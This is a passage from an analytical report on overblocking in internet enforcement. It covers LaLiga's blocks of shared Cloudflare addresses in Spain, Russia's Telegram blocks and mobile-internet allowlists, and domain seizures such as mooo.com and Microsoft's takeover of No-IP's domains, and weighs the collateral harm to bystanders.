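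Cloudflare appealed on 8 March 2026, according to Nemeroff and Terrell's *Standing up for the open Internet* on the company's blog. On 17 July, the administrative court for Lazio rejected its challenges to the fine and the platform. In a statement carried in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, Cloudflare promised a further appeal and objected that Italy had let private parties block large amounts of lawful content without government supervision or meaningful checks. The scheme and its extension to resolvers stand for now.

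### Spain, from the court order to the block

Spain's blocks are based on a ruling of 18 December 2024 by Commercial Court No. 6 in Barcelona. LaLiga obtained it together with Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, which broadcasts league matches on Movistar Plus+. The order binds Spain's largest internet providers, including Telefónica's own, so the same corporate group is both a claimant and a provider that must obey.

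The order is dynamic, which Van der Sar explains means that LaLiga and Telefónica can keep adding "successor" addresses based on their own assessment, and the providers must block them. The blocks usually begin shortly before a match and end after the broadcast. Van der Sar says hundreds of addresses are blocked each match weekend, while LaLiga puts the figure at about 3,000.

No step in this sequence requires anyone to check which other sites use an address. The providers might be able to check, but the order requires them to block and gives them no evident reward for checking. A judge examined the general case for blocking in 2024, but the addresses that providers block on a given Saturday may have been added much later, and the sites behind them may have changed since.

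The first blocks of shared Cloudflare addresses came in February 2025, and the cause did not become public for over a week. Customers of Movistar and Digi found that apparently random websites would not load at home but worked in tests on mobile phones. Some suspected Cloudflare, but many sites using it worked normally. A systems administrator then published a test of the route to one Cloudflare address from 230 points across Spain, which showed that the failures were concentrated on the two providers. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis* says providers gave customers no useful explanation, and mentions unconfirmed reports that some customers received extra mobile data instead.

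LaLiga gave the first indication of the cause when it announced late one Sunday that it had "deactivated" DuckVision, a pirate sports-streaming app with more than 200,000 active users in Spain, and accused Cloudflare of protecting it. Telefónica and Digi then said only that they complied with court orders. On 15 February LaLiga confirmed that blocks it had requested had caused the disruption. It said that it had chosen the addresses deliberately and would continue blocking, whereas in Austria the rights holder had disowned the addresses within days.

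TorrentFreak also questioned how much the DuckVision block could achieve. LaLiga described the service behind Cloudflare as a web application that invited people to download an Android app. If the app fetched its streams from elsewhere, blocking the Cloudflare address would have hidden the download page from new users but left the existing 200,000 able to watch. The block would then have made the many unrelated sites at that address unreachable for very little benefit.

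During that first season, blocks also stayed in place for hours, days or even weeks after the matches they were meant to protect. Data that TorrentFreak reviewed the following season suggested that providers had begun to lift them much faster. Lifting them sooner did not hurt the league, since a block has no purpose once the broadcast is over. This suggests that the extra harm in the first season came more from carelessness than from anything the scheme required.

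In 2026 the blocking spread to other sports. LaLiga also began targeting the VPN companies whose services let viewers get around the blocks, with mixed results. In May a Spanish court declined to fine NordVPN over a LaLiga blocking order, and in September LaLiga was seeking to put major VPN companies on an EU piracy watch list, according to Van der Sar. The watch list complaint concerned affiliate marketing, in which a company pays other websites to send it customers.

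Then, on 7 November, the blocks hit Movistar's support forum. It became unreachable shortly after 22:00, and at 22:17 a user of X pointed to LaLiga as the cause. After almost two years of blocks, the public could diagnose the problem in minutes, when it had taken over a week in February 2025. Movistar belongs to Telefónica, and the notice that Digi's customers saw named another Telefónica company, Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, as one of those that had requested the block.

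### LaLiga's case and Cloudflare's reply

LaLiga says that piracy costs it 600 to 700 million euros a year. It has a court order for the blocking and argues that Cloudflare left it no other choice. In a February 2025 statement, reproduced in full by TorrentFreak, LaLiga said that Cloudflare protected more than half of the addresses that illegally distributed its matches. It said it had asked Cloudflare several times to stop serving the pirates, and that Cloudflare most recently refused on 7 February. It also said it had proof that each blocked address carried illegal content alongside the lawful sites.

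LaLiga also claims that Cloudflare profits from putting pirates and honest businesses behind the same addresses. It says Cloudflare does this so that nobody can block the pirates without also blocking the businesses, using its lawful customers as a shield without their knowledge. The league extended the accusation beyond football to fraud, counterfeiting and human trafficking. It said it had found child sexual abuse material behind two Cloudflare addresses and had reported this to the police. In May 2025, LaLiga told TorrentFreak that blocking had reduced piracy by 40 to 60%.

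Cloudflare replies that virtually all large cloud services use shared addresses. It says that LaLiga understood this and went ahead with the blocking anyway, putting its commercial interests above the right of millions of people to reach lawful sites. Cloudflare has a procedure for putting rights holders in touch with the companies that host content it does not host itself. It has also warned that a block could one day stop someone in Spain from reaching an emergency service. That risk is hard to dismiss, because LaLiga has no obligation to find out who shares an address.

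Cloudflare's argument about shared addresses is stronger than LaLiga's. CDNs would pool addresses even if there were no pirates. LaLiga can prove that an address carries a pirate stream, but that doesn't show how many other sites use the same address. LaLiga also describes the blocks as "not a broad or indiscriminate block". That is true of how it selects addresses, but each block affects every site at the address, whether or not it carries pirate streams.

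Cloudflare has a weaker case for continuing to serve the pirates. If it stopped, internet providers could block the pirates' own servers with far less risk to others. Cloudflare could also move customers who attract repeated, well-founded complaints to a separate set of addresses. Either step would probably reduce the damage to its other customers, though neither would end piracy, and Cloudflare would have to judge complaints from rights holders, who are sometimes wrong. Even if LaLiga is right about Cloudflare's conduct, the blocks also harm shop owners who use Cloudflare and had no part in that conduct.

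Whether the blocks are worth it depends partly on how much money they recover, and so on how many pirate viewers would pay if they could not watch for free. LaLiga's figures for losses and for the fall in piracy do not show this. If blocking recovered a tenth of the stated losses, a share chosen only for illustration, the league would gain €60–70 million a year, or about €1.30 for each of Spain's roughly 49 million inhabitants. The blocks would then do more harm than the league gains if losing access to websites on match days harmed the average resident by more than €1.30 a year. No one has measured that harm, but OONI's count of affected domains makes it hard to assume that it is close to zero. Society as a whole would also gain less than the league, because most of the recovered money would come from viewers.

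### Why the harm has lasted almost two years

In Australia a telecoms carrier noticed the problem and told the agency, which had no reason to keep the block once it knew. Spain's largest provider, Telefónica, sells subscriptions to the football that the blocks protect, so it had very little incentive to step in, as TorrentFreak pointed out in 2025. Digi does not have that conflict, but a provider that ignored the court order would take a legal risk to help websites that are not its customers.

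The Spanish blocks also receive little supervision. Masnick and Moody, in *piracy shield*, a collection of articles on the American site Techdirt, argue that the blocks have a flimsy legal basis and lack oversight and accountability. The second charge is persuasive even if one doesn't accept the first, because the claimants themselves can add addresses. In Austria, an authority must review and authorise each block under consumer protection law before a provider applies it, and RTR has suggested this procedure as a model for other fields. However, the authority had not yet received a case when RTR wrote that, and the procedure might be too slow for a live match. A regulator could still approve in advance a list of addresses that nobody may block, and let the league act quickly on the rest.

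The damage also comes in short episodes and falls on people who seldom know one another. A small business loses some orders on a Saturday evening, and its site works again by Sunday. The owner may never connect the lost orders to the block, and has little reason to hire a lawyer if she does. LaLiga has a mailbox for complaints, and in 2025 it told TorrentFreak that it had received no formal ones. Like ASIC's single complaint, this mainly shows how hard it is for bystanders to find out who is responsible. A block that lasted all week would have done more harm but would probably have met resistance sooner.

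Some of the damage may help LaLiga. The owner of each blocked site has a reason to complain to Cloudflare or leave it, and LaLiga tells these customers that Cloudflare is to blame. LaLiga has not said that it wants to pressure them, and the blocks would make sense without that motive. But it loses little when the blocks hit Cloudflare's lawful customers, and it might gain if Cloudflare gave in. Cloudflare can cite the same customers as proof that address blocking is intolerable. Both sides could reduce the harm, but whichever did so first would weaken its bargaining position.

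Parliament has not broken the deadlock. In October 2025 a committee of Congress, the lower house, rejected a proposal against the blocks, and the blocks have since expanded. The league has a definite sum of money at stake and one organisation to speak for it, while most of the people harmed by the blocks don't know they have a reason to complain.

The support forum was a rare case of a bystander with influence over the scheme, because it belonged to the Telefónica group, whose broadcasting arm shares control of the list with LaLiga. The group was therefore better placed than any other victim to ask for a check on shared addresses. Moving the forum to Amazon put it back online but did not change the blocking system. Van der Sar could not establish who had moved it or whether the block was the reason.

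## Blocking cloud address ranges to reach a moving target

In April 2018 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked more than 18 million IP addresses to shut out the messaging app Telegram, but it kept working for most Russians. LaLiga's blocks, by comparison, cover about 3,000 addresses on a match weekend. Telegram could move to a new address within minutes, so Roskomnadzor blocked whole ranges around the addresses it found. Most of the harm fell on other companies that used the same cloud providers.

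### From Telegram's addresses to Amazon's and Google's

The dispute began in July 2017, when the FSB, Russia's security service, demanded the encryption keys to Telegram's messages under an anti-terrorism law. Telegram answered that it could not supply them because the keys to its secret chats exist only on users' devices, according to *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), a study that draws on 23 interviews with Russian engineers, internet providers, journalists and activists. On 13 April 2018, a Moscow court ordered immediate restrictions on access to the app.

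The following Monday, 16 April, Roskomnadzor at first told internet providers to block only Telegram's own addresses. Telegram had prepared for this and switched to addresses in Amazon's cloud. Many users also set up proxies, servers that relay traffic. A post on a network engineers' mailing list, *Russian government blocked 2mln IPs at 16/04/2018*, notes that many of these ran on Amazon too.

By that evening Roskomnadzor had blocked ranges of Amazon addresses to reach Telegram. Meduza's *Russia's state censor blocks hundreds of thousands of IP addresses* (2018) counted four ranges, three of them /15s (131,072 addresses each) and one a /14 (262,144), for a total of 655,360 addresses. An unofficial copy of the blocklist cited a decision by the prosecutor general's office, technically separate from the court ruling, as the legal basis for blocking them. Ermoshina and Musiani, however, read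 the ruling itself as covering anyone who provided Telegram with infrastructure. In either case, nothing suggests that a judge weighed the effect on Amazon's other customers.

Russia's censor blocked Google's cloud next, and by 17 April the total had reached almost 16 million addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram*. By 20 April it was 18.858 million, or about one in every 230 IPv4 addresses. That count comes from an engineer whose message Huf (2018) quotes in *Russian government blocked 18mln IPs at 20/04/2018*. His list of blocked ranges also includes some belonging to Microsoft and the hosting companies DigitalOcean, OVH and Hetzner. One Amazon range on the list, a /13, holds 524,288 addresses.

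A week later the blocklist included addresses of Facebook, Twitter and two of Russia's biggest internet companies, Yandex and VKontakte. Roskomnadzor removed them after two hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Twitter, Facebook Blacklisted in Russia's Telegram Ban*.

### What stopped working

Meduza's *The damage done* lists dozens of services that failed in the first two weeks. A Moscow cinema had trouble selling tickets online, and the flight-booking site Kupibilet warned customers that some ticketing systems had problems. Some dental scanners stopped working because they could not reach the cloud servers that check their licences. The supermarket chain O'Key could not process online orders for about half a day.

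Some of the damage was indirect. Many Russian websites kept out automated visitors with Google's reCAPTCHA test, which began to fail when Roskomnadzor blocked Google's addresses. The association of motor insurers sold only a quarter of its usual number of policies on 23 April and blamed the loss of reCAPTCHA. The video site Coub switched the test off and reportedly got thousands of fake accounts.

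Roskomnadzor gave conflicting accounts of the damage. On 18 April its head, Alexander Zharov, told the newspaper Izvestia that the agency had had to shut down entire networks, some with over half a million addresses used by "law-abiding companies" (Vasilyeva and Ebel, 2018, *Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app*). But when Meduza compiled its list more than a week later, the agency denied that its blocks had disrupted online services. Meduza could not confirm the cause of each failure, although all the reports began after the blocking did. In early May the agency acknowledged disruption to 400 websites (Meduza, 2018, *Russia's federal censor unblocks several million Google IP addresses*).

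That number is probably far too low. Ermoshina and Musiani report that Roskomnadzor's hotline had received more than 46,000 complaints by late April, though many may have concerned the same services. One property company estimated its losses at about five million roubles after ten days without its website. In all, 150 organisations filed complaints about collateral damage, and some of their cases reached the European Court of Human Rights.

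### Why the damage grew while Telegram stayed up

A simple model shows why blocking faster would not have helped much. Suppose Roskomnadzor takes T minutes to find and block Telegram's current address, Telegram takes m minutes to move to a new one, and each block covers a range of N addresses. Telegram is then offline for m out of every T + m minutes, and each cycle adds N addresses to the blocklist.

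With invented but plausible values of T = 60, m = 2 and N = 131,072 (a /15), Telegram is offline about 3% of the time, and the blocklist grows by about three million addresses a day. If the regulator cuts T to 10 minutes, Telegram is offline about 17% of the time, but the blocklist grows by almost 16 million addresses a day. Each minute of downtime requires blocking N/m addresses, or 65,536 in this example, however fast the regulator works. That number falls only if the regulator blocks smaller ranges or the target takes longer to move.

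The model favours the regulator by leaving out Telegram's ability to use several addresses at once and the proxies many users had. However, it also favours Telegram by assuming that it can always find an address outside the blocked ranges. Blocking every cloud provider would eventually make it much harder for Telegram to move, so blocking whole ranges could in principle work. But blocking on that scale would also cut off much of the foreign internet, and Roskomnadzor stopped well short of it.

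Roskomnadzor's blocks hit few addresses that Telegram was using. The engineer Leonid Evdokimov, whose analysis Ermoshina and Musiani cite, found that Telegram was using only 18 of three million blocked Amazon addresses, or one in about 167,000. Many of the others were probably idle, but the ratio is so extreme that this hardly matters. Soldo and colleagues' filtering problem involves choosing ranges to block from a list of bad addresses, and Roskomnadzor's list went out of date as soon as the regulator acted.

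Telegram also survived because some providers did not enforce the block. Small and medium-sized ones often ignored the order, and some faked compliance. Roskomnadzor monitored providers with a device called Revizor, and these providers set up a small separate network that made sites appear blocked to the device while customers could still open them. One equipment vendor openly advertised this kind of deception.

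### Pressure on the cloud companies

Roskomnadzor may also have hoped that the damage would push Amazon and Google into expelling Telegram. Evdokimov said the regulator had taken the networks hostage. Roskomnadzor's deputy head, V. A. Subbotin, said on 25 April that the two companies knew exactly which addresses Telegram was using and could isolate them. LaLiga made a similar complaint about Cloudflare. Subbotin had a point, because a cloud company can remove one customer without affecting the rest, while a regulator outside the cloud has to guess which addresses to block.

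In late April Roskomnadzor said that contact with Amazon had brought no positive results, "perhaps for political reasons", according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Google's press office declined to comment. On 17 April the regulator had also ordered Apple and Google to remove Telegram from their Russian app stores, and neither did so at once. Apple stopped distributing Telegram's updates for a time, which Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, resented. He repeatedly praised Amazon and Google for letting Telegram keep using their platforms.

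The companies also had reasons to resist. Bloomberg's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018) quotes the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden warning that the companies would become "witting collaborators" in censorship if they cut Telegram off. The blocks did the most harm to Russian businesses and their customers, who had little influence over Amazon.

They had more influence at home. The Moscow Times' *Russian Tech Firms Rebuke Regulator Over Telegram Ban* (2018) reports that Yandex and VKontakte protested publicly, and that on 27 April the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the pursuit of Telegram "must not interfere with other services".

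### The retreat, 2018 to 2020

Roskomnadzor lifted the blocks in stages. On 8 May it unblocked six Google ranges containing 3.7 million addresses. Later that month Evdokimov used flaws in the blocking system to make a public graph of the number of blocked addresses spell "Digital Resistance" in Morse code. Roskomnadzor then cleared expired domains from its blocklist, and the number of blocked addresses fell from 15 million to 11 million.

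Another 2.7 million Amazon addresses stayed blocked until January 2019. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Roskomnadzor said that Telegram had stopped using them "a long time ago". Bystanders included owners of Ariston boilers, who had trouble controlling their heating remotely.

Telegram kept growing in Russia during the ban, though it might have grown faster without it. EWDN's *One year after ban, Telegram still accessible from Russia with growing audience* reports that the audience research company Mediascope counted 3.7 million daily users in the month the ban began and 4.4 million the following February. Almost half needed a VPN. The better-known claim that Telegram's audience doubled, from 15 million to 30 million by mid-2020, relies on the company's own figures.

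Roskomnadzor lifted the ban on 18 June 2020 and praised Durov's readiness to fight terrorism and extremism. The communications ministry gave two reasons: blocking Telegram was technically impossible, and Telegram had agreed to block channels linked to terrorism or drug sales. The first is more convincing, because Telegram had already deleted almost 5,000 chats and channels allegedly run by terrorist groups by June 2017, before the ban. Neither reason concerns the encryption keys that the dispute was originally about.

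The state also needed the app. Government agencies had asked Roskomnadzor to lift the ban so that they could use Telegram legally, according to The Independent's *Telegram*, and many regional coronavirus task forces were publishing their daily updates there.

### Filtering by type of traffic

By then Russia was already building a different system. Re: Russia, an analysis site, traces the effort to the failure of 2018. A 2019 "sovereign internet" law requires every provider to install inspection equipment known by its Russian initials, TSPU. The equipment reads passing traffic and recognises an app by the pattern of its packets, so it can slow or stop Telegram at any address. According to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), Roskomnadzor controls the equipment directly, so providers can no longer pretend to comply. Some have routed traffic around it, and courts have fined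 them for doing so.

This addresses both weaknesses of the 2018 block and, in principle, spares other customers of the same cloud. But it creates a new risk for bystanders, because the equipment can mistake lawful traffic for the target's or fail under heavy traffic. Mediazona cites a telecoms source who said the equipment sometimes cannot handle the volume and lets blocked sites through.

Overloaded filters may also have cut off services they were not meant to block. On 3 April 2026 banking apps and card payments failed across Russia. The Moscow metro let passengers in without paying, and a regional zoo asked visitors for cash, TRT World reports. According to Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026), the cause was reportedly an overload of filters used to block VPNs. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, mentioned only a technical problem, and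 some Russian media deleted reports that linked the outage to blocking. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, who promoted it, has an interest in it. Outsiders can find an error in an address list by reading the list, but they cannot inspect a filter's rules.

### Telegram again, 2025 and 2026

Roskomnadzor began by blocking voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025, then tightened its restrictions on Telegram in February 2026. In the first ten days of April, the success rate of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN fell to 5%, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. In July, the FSB charged Durov in absentia with assisting terrorism, and the operator of the .me domain took Telegram's short-link domain, t.me, offline.

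The new filters blocked Telegram, which blocking 18 million addresses had failed to do, but many users got around them with VPNs. OSW estimates that 40% or more of Russians use VPNs. The government then acted against VPNs, and from mid-April more than 20 large Russian platforms, including Sberbank, Yandex and the state services portal, restricted access for anyone who had one switched on. People who used a VPN to read Telegram had to turn it off to use their bank. People also had difficulty reaching online medical services, supermarkets and the railways' website.

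The Telegram block also harmed the government's supporters. In the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels lost 17%, because opposition readers were more likely to have a VPN already. Soldiers at the front relied on the app, and governors of border regions used it to warn of drone attacks. In a survey by the main industrial employers' association, 85% of companies called the effects of internet restrictions on their business "critical" or "significant", but that figure covers all the restrictions, not just the Telegram block.

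The public reaction was unusually open for wartime Russia. Sergei Mironov, who leads a party that supports the government, called those behind the block "scoundrels", according to the Moscow Times opinion piece *I'm in Russia. By Blocking Telegram, the Kremlin Is Shooting Itself* (2026). The state pollster recorded a fall in support for President Putin's policies from 75.1% in January to 67.8% in early April, though taxes and prices were also rising, so the block cannot explain the whole fall. OSW expected the government to continue anyway, and it has. By late July, users were reporting disruptions on KakaoTalk and BiP, foreign messengers some had switched to, according to a Ukrainian government agency cited in Internetua's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026).

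### Shutdowns and the allowlist

Since May 2025 Russian authorities have also been switching off mobile internet across whole districts. The official reason is that Ukrainian drones use mobile networks to navigate, and by December 2025 there were about 2,000 shutdowns a month (Carnegie Politika, 2025). In March 2026 central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks. During shutdowns taxi apps stop working, many shops cannot take cards, and people look for Wi-Fi, since home connections usually stay on. Mediazona points out that drone strikes in southern Russia have continued. This is evidence against the policy but does not prove that it fails, because nobody knows how many strikes there would have been without the shutdowns.

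To soften the effects, the digital ministry introduced an allowlist of services that must stay reachable during a shutdown. The list started with 57 websites in September 2025. By November 2026 it held more than 900 services, and the minister, Maksut Shadaev, said it had almost reached the limit of what operators' equipment could handle, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

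An allowlist is the extreme case of overblocking. The stated target is a drone's data connection, so every lawful site or service not on the list becomes collateral damage. In the formula for expected harm, D, the sum now covers almost every domain instead of those at a few addresses. OONI looked up 9.2 million domains for its study of Spain, and 900 services would be about 0.01% of that, although one service may use many domains. The only practical question is which services to put on the list, so there is little point in estimating who will be hit.

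An allowlist also shifts the burden to the bystander, because each site has to persuade an official to let it in, whereas an official who blocks by address must find a reason to list that address. Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, reports that there is no open application process or single public register, and that a listed service must generally keep its servers in Russia. According to Mediazona, banks that refused to install the FSB's interception equipment lost their places on the list. Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov's channel to 'white list' of sites* (2026) reports that the ministry added Solovyov's channel, along with a supermarket chain and LizaAlert, which searches for missing people.

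Being on the list does not guarantee access either. In late July, Sberbank was on the list but would not load on any of the four largest mobile networks. Nobody has explained why, but a listed site can fail if it depends on an unlisted one, as Russian insurers depended on Google's reCAPTCHA in 2018.

Address sharing can also make a filter let too much through. If a shop on the whitelist shares an address with a VPN service, a filter that checks only addresses admits both. In August 2026 the ministry told hosting companies and CDNs to move listed sites into separate address ranges, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). The change would make shutdowns more thorough, because unlisted sites would no longer share addresses with listed ones.

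Mobile internet restrictions that began as an emergency measure are now routine. In July 2026 only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the district around Moscow ran without restrictions, and about 12% in the border regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod, according to network-monitoring data that Aris cites. Mobile data use fell by 22% nationally in the first half of the year. Sergey Anokhin, head of the mobile operator VimpelCom, has proposed giving full access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as human. That would restore service to most people, but payment terminals, alarms and other machines that use mobile data might still be cut off.

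## Seizing or suspending a domain that other people use

Thousands of people can share a domain name, as they can share an IP address, and taking down the domain cuts all of them off, usually worldwide. US authorities took down mooo.com by mistake in 2011. Microsoft took down 23 domains of a company called No-IP in 2014, and the .me registry took down Telegram's t.me in July 2026. The intended targets were a small fraction of the names and pages that went offline.

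### Why one domain can have thousands of users

Some companies give customers subdomains, which are names under a domain the company owns, such as alice.example.com and bob.example.com. Other services, such as link shorteners and social networks, give each user a page whose address comes after a slash, as in example.com/alice.

In either case the registry records only the name servers for example.com and has no record of Alice or Bob. The company runs those name servers and can delete one customer's name from them in minutes. Only the website's operator can remove a single page, because the DNS doesn't use the part of an address after the slash.

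Anyone who wants to stop one customer without the company's help can therefore either suspend the whole domain or move it to other name servers, which refuse the malicious names and give correct answers for the rest. The second option, which Microsoft tried with No-IP, spares bystanders if it works, but the new servers need an up-to-date source for everyone's records and enough capacity for all the queries.

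### mooo.com, 2011

FreeDNS, a service at afraid.org, lets people create names under domains that its users share. The most popular of these, mooo.com, stopped working normally at about 9:30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday, 11 February 2011, according to a FreeDNS statement quoted in HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had seized it in an operation against child sexual abuse material. TorrentFreak reported at the time that ICE had persuaded a district court judge to sign a warrant, and had then asked the registries to point the listed domains to a server with a warning notice. The seizure surprised the owner of FreeDNS, who said that his service had never allowed such abuse.

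Every name under mooo.com now led to the government's server. People who tried to visit a personal page or a small company's site saw a notice about child pornography, with a warning that first offenders faced up to 30 years in prison. One site owner publicly told his visitors that he had never dealt in such material and that all of mooo.com was affected.

ICE admitted the mistake about a week later. In an email quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Finally Admits It Totally Screwed Up* (2011), a spokesperson said that the operation had targeted ten websites and that "a higher level domain name and linked sites were inadvertently seized". That wording suggests the target was one subdomain of mooo.com and somebody put the parent domain on the list instead. TorrentFreak could not find out who had made the error, but its tests showed that the government's server had a specific setting for mooo.com. The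 server answered requests for that name with the child pornography notice and requests for a randomly chosen domain with a copyright notice.

The usual figure for the damage is 84,000 sites. TorrentFreak reported it without saying who counted the sites, and ICE's statement gave no number. An article from The Register, excerpted in LinuxSecurity's *Unprecedented domain seizure shutters 84000 sites*, more cautiously says "as many as 84,000" website addresses. The figure is best read as the approximate number of names under mooo.com, some of which probably led to no working site. Reason's *Web of Libel* says that ten of the 84,000 were under suspicion, but this seems to confuse the ten targets of the whole operation with sites under mooo.com.

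The authorities reversed the seizure on Sunday, about a day and a half after it began. The notice took another three days to disappear completely because many resolvers had stored the address of the government's server. An agency can reduce this delay by setting a short storage time for the new records before it seizes a domain.

An error page would have done much less harm than this notice. Visitors usually retry a site that is down, but they may never return to one that showed them a government seal and a reference to child pornography. Search engines also copied the notice, and TorrentFreak still found innocent sites labelled with it on Bing after the seizure ended. Many of the site owners ran small businesses, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Department of Homeland Security Mistakenly Shuts Down 84,000 Web Sites* (2011). The Department of Homeland Security,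 ICE's parent agency, announced that it had seized ten domains but did not mention mooo.com.

### No-IP, 2014

Microsoft knew it was taking over shared domains, and it had a plan for the innocent users. No-IP, owned by Vitalwerks, provides dynamic DNS. Most home internet connections have an IP address that changes from time to time, which makes it hard to reach a home computer or camera from elsewhere. A customer picks a name such as example.no-ip.org, and No-IP updates the record whenever the address changes. The service is just as convenient for criminals tracking the computers they have infected.

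Microsoft was targeting two families of malware, njRAT and njw0rm, which it blamed for 7.4 million infections of Windows computers in a year. According to Microsoft, 93% of the domains that the malware used were on No-IP (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Microsoft also told a federal court in Nevada that security companies had been reporting abuse of No-IP for a year and that No-IP had not done enough about it.

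On 26 June 2014, after hearing only from Microsoft, the court gave the company temporary control of 23 domains that carried essentially all of No-IP's free service, as Krebs on Security (2014) reported. No-IP learned of the case at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone handed its chief executive the order at his home, so it had no chance to correct Microsoft's account before the court ruled.

#### Why Microsoft's plan failed

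The order required the registries to list Microsoft's name servers for the 23 domains. Microsoft meant to send queries for the malicious names to a sinkhole and answer all other queries correctly, but most of the innocent names stopped working too.

No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) blames misconfigured servers that could not handle No-IP's usual load of billions of queries a day. Even one billion a day averages about 11,600 a second, and busy periods would be well above that. Microsoft mentioned only a "technical error". EFF, an American digital rights group, thought Microsoft had probably lacked the capacity but noted that outsiders could not see the details. Microsoft said at 6 a.m. on 1 July that it had fixed the problem, and No-IP replied that it had not.

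Microsoft appears to have prepared poorly. It told the court that it wanted to let traffic through to other subdomains, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". No-IP advertised more than 18 million users. One was the EFF lawyer who wrote about the case, who used the service to fix his parents' computer from another city. If Microsoft was unsure whether No-IP had any innocent users, it had little reason to build servers for millions of them. The same phrase may have led the judge to think that few people would notice if the plan failed.

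#### Four million, five million or 1.8 million

Reports of the damage give several numbers, which mostly count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 18,400 | Hostnames that Microsoft accused | Microsoft, in court |
| 22,000 | The accused hostnames, in a later account | No-IP |
| About 2,000 | Accused hostnames still active on 30 June | No-IP |
| 4 million | Hostnames offline, as first reported | No-IP |
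| Nearly 5 million | Hostnames under the 23 domains | No-IP |
| 1.8 million | Customers who ran those hostnames | No-IP |

The 4 million and the 5 million both refer to hostnames. The lower figure came from No-IP's marketing manager during the outage, so it may have been a rough estimate or left out names that still worked. Headlines then called the hostnames "sites", although many of them led to cameras, home computers or office phone systems. No-IP first reported 1.8 million "customer websites and devices", but in a press release two weeks after the seizure, No-IP (2014) said that 1.8 million customers operated the nearly 5 million hostnames. That is about 2.8 each, which is plausible for people with several devices.

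All the estimates of the damage come from No-IP, which had a reason to give high ones, and Microsoft acknowledged only that "some customers" were affected. But there is little doubt about the proportion of names covered by the order that had nothing to do with the malware. EFF calculated it at 99.6%. It would still be above 99% if No-IP had only half as many hostnames as it claimed, and it rises to 99.96% if only the 2,000 active malicious names are counted as malware.

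The number of hostnames is a poor measure of how much each customer lost. No-IP's press release describes a graduate student, Steve Smith, whose mobile game depended on the service and stopped working just after Apple had published it. Users gave it bad reviews, and an update took almost a week to pass Apple's checks. Another customer, Jim Kippling, could not view the cameras that let his ageing father live fairly independently. No-IP picked these examples, but many comments under its blog post describe similar problems. Several customers had moved their machines to other names to get back online. They had to reconfigure each machine, including some that were hard to reach, and returning the domains did not undo that work.

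#### The return of the domains and the settlement

On 2 July No-IP and its lawyers contacted Microsoft, which agreed to return the domains before the court had ruled. The registries restored 22 of them that day and the last on 3 July. Resolvers needed up to another day to pick up the change, so the last users should have been back online on 4 July, four days after the outage began.

The companies settled the following week on confidential terms, and Microsoft dropped the case. In a statement printed in The Register's *What's that burning tire smell?*, Microsoft conceded that Vitalwerks was "not knowingly involved with the subdomains used to support malware". It also said that it had found malware No-IP had missed, and that No-IP took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence. The companies agreed to disable the malicious subdomains permanently.

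That statement supports part of each side's case. No-IP had failed to notice malware on its service, but it acted promptly when Microsoft showed it the evidence, as it said it would have done if Microsoft had just emailed. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, likewise told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and the police.

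Microsoft's best argument for going further is that deleting names one at a time does not stop people who can register new ones for free. It also argued that the case should be kept secret because the criminals would move to another provider if they heard about it. EFF points out that this is a reason to hide the case from the criminals, but not from No-IP. A provider might tip off its customers, deliberately or by accident, but Microsoft conceded that No-IP was not working with the criminals.

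#### What the seizure achieved

The seizure also disrupted hackers that Microsoft had not been looking for. Kaspersky's *Gone fubar* (2014) quotes Costin Raiu, a researcher at the security company, who estimated that the seizure had affected at least 25% of the advanced hacking groups Kaspersky was tracking. The affected groups included the operators of Flame and Turla, two well-known espionage tools. Such groups are hard to disrupt, so this was a considerable benefit, at least for a few days.

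Raiu said only that the groups were affected "in some form", and some may have had other ways to reach their malware. Some of their hostnames led to what looked like Microsoft's sinkhole. Others may have failed along with the innocent names, and if so, part of the benefit came from the same failure that hurt bystanders. After the domains went back to No-IP, any malicious name that nobody had identified could start working again. Microsoft could have kept the benefit of the sinkhole and avoided nearly all the damage by arranging with No-IP to redirect only the malicious names.

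Measurements of dynamic DNS from the time show why security companies disagreed about No-IP. Lemos cites an OpenDNS analysis that found that an average of 4% of dynamic DNS domains were malicious. Cisco, however, classed 20% of requests to dynamic DNS names as malicious and blocked them, compared with 1% of all web traffic. Both figures can be right, because an infected computer may contact its controller all day, while someone checking a home camera may connect only twice. Dynamic DNS therefore looks worse when a company counts requests than when it counts domains, and the domain count is the relevant one for collateral damage.

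### t.me, 2026

Telegram uses t.me for short links to its users, groups and channels. *Cybercrime link as t.me gets taken down* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the domain disappeared from the DNS shortly before 20:00 UTC on 13 July 2026. The registry for .me, Montenegro's national domain, had put t.me on serverHold. The outage was worldwide and was not caused by Russia's attempts to block Telegram at the time.

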